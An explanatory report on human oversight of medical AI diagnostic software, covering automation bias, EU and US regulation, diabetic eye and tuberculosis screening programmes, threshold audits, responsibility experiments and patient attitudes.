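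None of these studies tested full automation, since the endoscopists still had to search the bowel and judge each spot the software marked. The Polish study included no trainees. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps while using AI but showed no significant lasting gain, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period. It is therefore still unclear whether trainees learn from such software or come to depend on it.

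Full automation could plausibly be worse for novices, because it removes their practice in making diagnoses altogether. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* warns that even an alert that moves an urgent scan up the queue takes away a trainee's chance to first look at it without help. A trainee who always receives a finished diagnosis may never learn to recognise when it is wrong.

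In the invented example, the novice makes 39 more mistakes over 1,000 cases with steps than with the finished diagnosis. If that practice gave the novice the expert's skill, the same doctor would then make 41 fewer mistakes in every later 1,000 cases than a novice who had stayed with the finished diagnosis. That would offset the extra mistakes after about 950 more cases. But nobody has shown that novices learn this much from the steps, and the patients affected by the extra mistakes would not be the ones who benefited. Trainees should therefore get much of this practice on old cases with known diagnoses.

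### Measuring skill and changing settings

Old cases can also show which setting suits a user. A department could give each doctor a set of cases with the software's real results, and record how often the doctor corrects its errors and how often the doctor changes its correct results to wrong ones. The department should repeat this for each design under consideration, because both rates can change with the design, and for each task, because a doctor who is good at wrist fractures may be poor at elbow fractures.

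The test set needs many cases that the software gets wrong, but these make the overall score misleading. Suppose the software is wrong on half of 200 test cases. The invented novice with steps would be right on 127 of them, or 63.5%, while someone who accepted everything would be right on 50%. Checking would look like a success, although in practice it would reduce the novice's accuracy from 90% to 86.3%. The department therefore has to put the measured c and o into the formula with the software's accuracy on its own patients. Doctors may also become more suspicious during a test with so many errors, so mixing occasional test cases into ordinary practice sessions is also worthwhile.

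Small differences between doctors will be hard to measure. Suppose a doctor is tested on 300 software results, and corrects 35 of the 100 errors but wrongly changes six of the 200 correct results. If the software is right 90% of the time in routine use, this doctor's checking would improve accuracy by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3.1. So 300 test cases are too few to tell whether this doctor should check more or less. Such tests are more useful for finding doctors who are clearly good or bad at checking, and everyone else can keep the default.

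Novices should get more control over the software when tests show that the extra checking improves their diagnoses, rather than after a fixed number of years. Until then, someone who can judge the software's results should review the cases where a mistake would be serious. Doctors whose unaided performance falls should get more practice without the software. Everyone should retake the tests after a major update, because the new version may make errors they have not learned to spot.

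## What does human oversight require when the user cannot check the result?

Rules on medical AI usually assume that a clinician can catch the software's mistakes, but full automation is most attractive where nobody can. Software that reads X-rays by itself is far more useful to a clinic without a radiologist than to a clinic with one, but staff at the clinic without a radiologist can't tell when the software has misread an X-ray.

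### Skill, information, time and power

To oversee software case by case, a person needs the skill to judge this kind of result, enough information about the case, time to look at it, and the power to override the software. If any of these is missing, the review is a formality. The doctor with the child's forearm X-ray may have the image, half an hour, and full authority to reject the diagnosis, but still not know where the fracture line belongs. Checking can then make the results worse, as it did for the invented novice with the stepwise design.

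An interface can help or hinder with each of the four:

| Need | An interface can help by | An interface can hinder by |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Asking about things the user can judge, such as whether the image is sharp | Asking the user to approve a measurement they never learned to make |
| Information | Showing the original image with the findings marked on it | Showing only a verdict |
| Time | Flagging few enough cases for staff to examine properly | Flagging more cases than staff can handle |
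| Power | Letting the user reject the result and order another test | Offering only an "accept" button |

Curci and Esposito, in *An AI Act-Driven Design for Detecting Brain Tumors through Reconfiguration*, propose a screen that gives doctors information and the power to correct the software. It shows the software's result with a heat map of the brain scan. A doctor who disagrees can reject the result, click on the area where they see a tumour, and state how confident they are. The software then learns from these corrections, giving less weight to those made with low confidence. But the screen can't give doctors the skill to read a scan, and a doctor who is confident and wrong would teach the software the same mistake. Curci and Esposito have not yet tested the design with users.

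### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include much diagnostic software, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026).

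Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on what the system produces. This is a modest requirement, because a clinician can know about automation bias and still follow wrong advice. The article requires this and the other listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it doesn't mention the overseer's time. Skill is covered mainly in Article 26(2), which makes the organisation using the system responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*. Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems.

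Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise this division of duties. The developer has to make awareness of automation bias possible, but the bias also depends on conditions the hospital controls, such as workload. Enforcement is another problem. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognise automation bias.

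These duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK medical devices developments* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules but left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

Lawmakers also considered whether the AI Act's duties should apply directly to medical devices. In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), the campaign group Health Action International objected to a European Parliament proposal that would have kept the "high-risk" label for these devices but, in the group's view, removed any meaningful obligations. The final law kept the duties directly applicable, as Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* confirms. But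 this could still change before 2028. A separate Commission proposal would make the EU's medical device rules the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Parliament is due to vote on revising those rules in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

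### Independent review in US law

In the US, a clinician's ability to check decision-support software's recommendations helps determine whether the FDA regulates it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. Its recommendations must support a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

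In its 2022 guidance on how it applies these conditions, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer or the user has little time. In January 2026, it revised the guidance to be more lenient towards software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

A program that suggests an antibiotic and cites the guideline behind it could meet all four conditions. A program that reads X-rays can't, even if it gives a good explanation for its results. Independent review also depends on the clinician's experience, because a citation that lets a specialist check a recommendation may only reassure a newly qualified doctor. The law requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but they may still miss errors when they can.

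### Diabetic eye screening

When nobody in the clinic can review the result, regulators have to rely on evidence that the software is accurate enough by itself. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first program to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist interpreting the images. This damage to the blood vessels of the retina can cause blindness if doctors don't treat it in time. A staff member in a primary care clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software advises either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, unless the photographs are too poor to use.

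The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The software detected about 87% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and cleared about 90% of the others. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have more than mild retinopathy. At those rates, the software would refer about 87 of the 100 and miss the other 13. It would also refer about 90 people who don't have the condition.

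The clinic's staff can't pick out those 13 by looking at the photographs, but they can retake a blurred image, make sure that referred patients get an appointment, and send anyone with failing eyesight to a specialist whatever the software reports. They already have the skills for these jobs or can learn them quickly. The specialist will recognise the 90 false alarms but won't see the 13 missed patients, who have to wait until next year's screening or until symptoms appear.

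### Tuberculosis screening in Manila

In a tuberculosis programme in the Tondo district of Manila, staff could still judge an X-ray but no longer decided what followed from it. The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) began screening people there in May 2022 with an X-ray machine in a truck. At first, a radiologist read every image. From November, software scored each image from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of tuberculosis, and anyone with symptoms or a score above a threshold gave a sputum sample for laboratory testing. The radiologists were still on site but read only the images that scored above the threshold, so people with low scores and no symptoms went home without anyone having looked at their X-rays.

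Phillips, Galvan and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, interviewed staff, local doctors and participants about three months after the change. Staff liked the faster screening and the second opinion. But some who used to decide on referrals still felt responsible for the outcome and wanted the power to send a low-scoring patient for testing. Staff seem to have differed on whether they already had this power, since one person in the companion study described radiologists overriding the software to refer patients.

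Radiologists also had trouble when the software flagged an X-ray that looked normal to them, because they still had to report specific findings. One admitted to sometimes ticking the software's finding on the form "even though I don't agree". The form then appears to show that a specialist confirmed the finding, when the specialist disagreed with it. This radiologist had the skill and the information to judge the X-ray but no simple way to record it as "normal".

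### Moving oversight to the threshold

The programme's most important decision was where to set the referral threshold, which affected thousands of people. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff chose it. They ran the software on 641 earlier X-rays, from which radiologists had referred about 35% of people for testing. At a threshold of 27, the software would have referred the same share, so staff started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases. Matching the share doesn't guarantee that the software picks the same people, but it made the change easier for staff to accept.

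Laboratory capacity also limited the choice. The laboratory could test about 30 referrals a day, and the site screened up to 87 people. After two weeks, the software was referring 37.5% of them, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, they compared the results at higher thresholds:

| Threshold | Sputum tests | Cases found | Cases missed compared with a threshold of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
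| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 26 |
| 60 (manufacturer's recommendation) | 639 | 252 | 88 |

The team chose a threshold of 32, which saved about 57 tests for each case missed. Going from 32 to 60 would have saved only about 15 tests per missed case, and the manufacturer's threshold would have missed 26% of the known cases. Discovering this required laboratory results from many patients, because no one could have seen it by reviewing single X-rays, and acting on it required someone with the authority to change the setting.

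A low threshold can also flag more people than a programme can test. In *Iterative evaluation of mobile computer-assisted digital chest x-ray screening for TB*, a Nigerian programme initially flagged 41% of the people it screened. About 96 people a day needed a test, but the machines could run only 32 tests a day, so more than 35% of the samples had to go elsewhere or missed the 48-hour target.

### Audits and monitoring

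The Manila table includes only cases among people who gave a sample. Nobody knows how many people with low scores and no symptoms had tuberculosis, because the programme didn't test them. To find out, it would have to test some of them, chosen at random.

Such audits are expensive when missed cases are rare. Suppose 9,000 people go home without a test, and auditors test 300 of them and find no tuberculosis. The true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean about 90 missed cases. To lower that limit to nine cases, the auditors would have to test 3,000 people and again find no tuberculosis. Two cheaper but less certain methods are to have a radiologist read a sample of the low-scoring X-rays and to check whether any of these people later come to a health centre with tuberculosis.

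Monitoring can also reveal changes in the software's performance between audits. A sudden rise in the share of people flagged, or a fall in the share of flagged people who test positive, is a reason to investigate. MSF staff warned that a threshold chosen for one X-ray machine may not suit another, and Carnimeo and colleagues note that a new software version may need a new threshold. Older people and those with previous lung disease tended to get inflated scores, so a programme should review results for these groups separately.

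These tasks still require skill, information, time and power, but it may be an epidemiologist and a programme manager who need them rather than the person beside the patient. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* reports a similar proposal by Green to replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An institution would have to justify using an AI system and evaluate it, then submit it to democratic review. For a clinic without specialists, this is more realistic than expecting a nurse to catch errors on an X-ray. But it protects patients only if someone does the audits and can suspend the software when the results are bad.

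### The case for removing the human

Some ethicists argue that certain tasks should have no human in the loop. They set three conditions: the software is at least as accurate as human experts, an error would do little harm, and automation would bring large benefits through speed, accuracy or lower cost. They also exclude tasks whose value depends on a human doing them.

Their example is a program from Singapore that grades narrowing of the spinal canal on MRI scans. It performed about as well as specialists. The condition can be disabling but is not life-threatening, and a surgeon would still examine the patient and the scan before deciding on an operation. The proposal would therefore remove only the radiologist's reading of the scan. In countries with few radiologists, insisting on a human reader may mean that patients wait months for a reading or never get one.

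How much a country would gain from removing the radiologist depends on how many radiologists it has. With the program's help, radiologists took about three minutes per scan instead of ten, which would save Singapore roughly 7,800 hours a year on 67,000 scans. Removing the radiologist would save at most the other three minutes, or about 3,350 hours. Singapore can therefore get most of the time savings while radiologists still review the scans. In a hospital with no radiologist, requiring that review may prevent anyone from getting a result.

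However, a hospital without a radiologist may not have a spinal surgeon either, so the safeguard that makes errors less harmful may be missing where automation would help most. Tuberculosis also fails the low-harm condition, because it kills close to half of untreated patients. The Manila programme is better justified by comparing it with the alternatives. If software lets a team screen many more people, the team can find more cases overall, even if the software misses some that a radiologist would have caught. The second condition should therefore compare the harm from the software's errors with the harm from slower screening or none.

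### Who answers for a result nobody checked?

Critics of removing the human worry about accountability. The ethicists reply that in the spinal example the surgeon remains responsible for the patient's care. But a surgeon who relies on a software measurement they cannot check has responsibility without much control. It would be fairer to hold the developer responsible for the accuracy it promised, and the hospital for choosing the software, setting its threshold and auditing it.

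How an institution divides responsibility may also affect diagnoses. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), Liu and Wu tested this online with 96 licensed physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2, a language model. If the two disagreed, the physician could revise their answer. The physicians were randomly assigned to four groups, three of which read different statements about how physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility. Physicians in the "dynamic" group saw a reminder about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

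| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No special statement | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and developers equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Dynamic | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that clinicians check more effectively when they take all the blame. The dynamic group did significantly better than the group with no special statement (p = 0.004). The equal-responsibility group did worse, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

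Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI more and revised more diagnoses than those in the other two groups. The equal and dynamic groups did not differ significantly in how often they revised, but their final accuracy differed by 22 percentage points, so the number of revisions is a poor measure of oversight. Liu and Wu suggest that equal responsibility may have made physicians less careful, but they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. The results also combine correct and incorrect advice, so they don't show whether the dynamic group was better at telling them apart.

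The results for confidence are harder to interpret. Liu and Wu define calibration as the gap between a physician's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, scored 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The dynamic group's average gap was only 0.04. By that definition, such a small gap would mean the physicians had almost no confidence in their wrong answers and almost complete confidence in their right ones. Liu and Wu probably compared average confidence with average accuracy instead, which is a much easier test.

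The experiment needs repeating because it had 24 physicians in each group and involved no real patients or liability. Liu and Wu also warn that people may start to ignore the reminders over time. These physicians could form their own diagnoses, so a reminder gave them a reason to think again. A reminder would do little for a clinic worker who can't read a retinal photograph.

### What patients accept

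Patients may want a human involved even when the software is accurate. Popic, Marinovich and colleagues (2025), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, asked 40 Australian women to compare four ways of using AI. In the Australian programme, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. The AI could advise the radiologists, replace one of them, clear low-risk mammograms so that radiologists read only the rest, or work alone. In 2022, the women watched videos about AI and screening, then discussed the options in small groups.

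All the women rejected AI working alone, but they disagreed about the other three options. They wanted continued human control, good evidence that the AI worked, time to get used to it, and a convincing reason for the change. But they meant different things by control. Some wanted a person to look at every mammogram. Others thought control could mean choosing a cautious threshold and saving radiologists' time for difficult cases, much as the Manila programme did. Some women also suggested that humans review a sample of the mammograms the AI had cleared.

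Better accuracy would probably persuade some of these women but not all. Some would accept AI that matched radiologists, while others wanted it to be right 100% of the time, which no radiologist achieves. Their answers assumed that radiologists were available. Popic and colleagues conclude that some women will keep objecting to AI making final decisions if clinicians can do the same job. That conclusion does not address what women would accept if the alternative were no screening.

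In Manila, where the software gave faster results to people used to long queues, some participants trusted it too much. One man believed it "can detect all your diseases", and some thought a low score meant they were healthy. A patient with another lung disease could therefore go home wrongly reassured, because the software screens only for tuberculosis. Clinics should tell patients which disease the software looks for, whether a person has seen the image, and which symptoms they should come back for even after a normal result.
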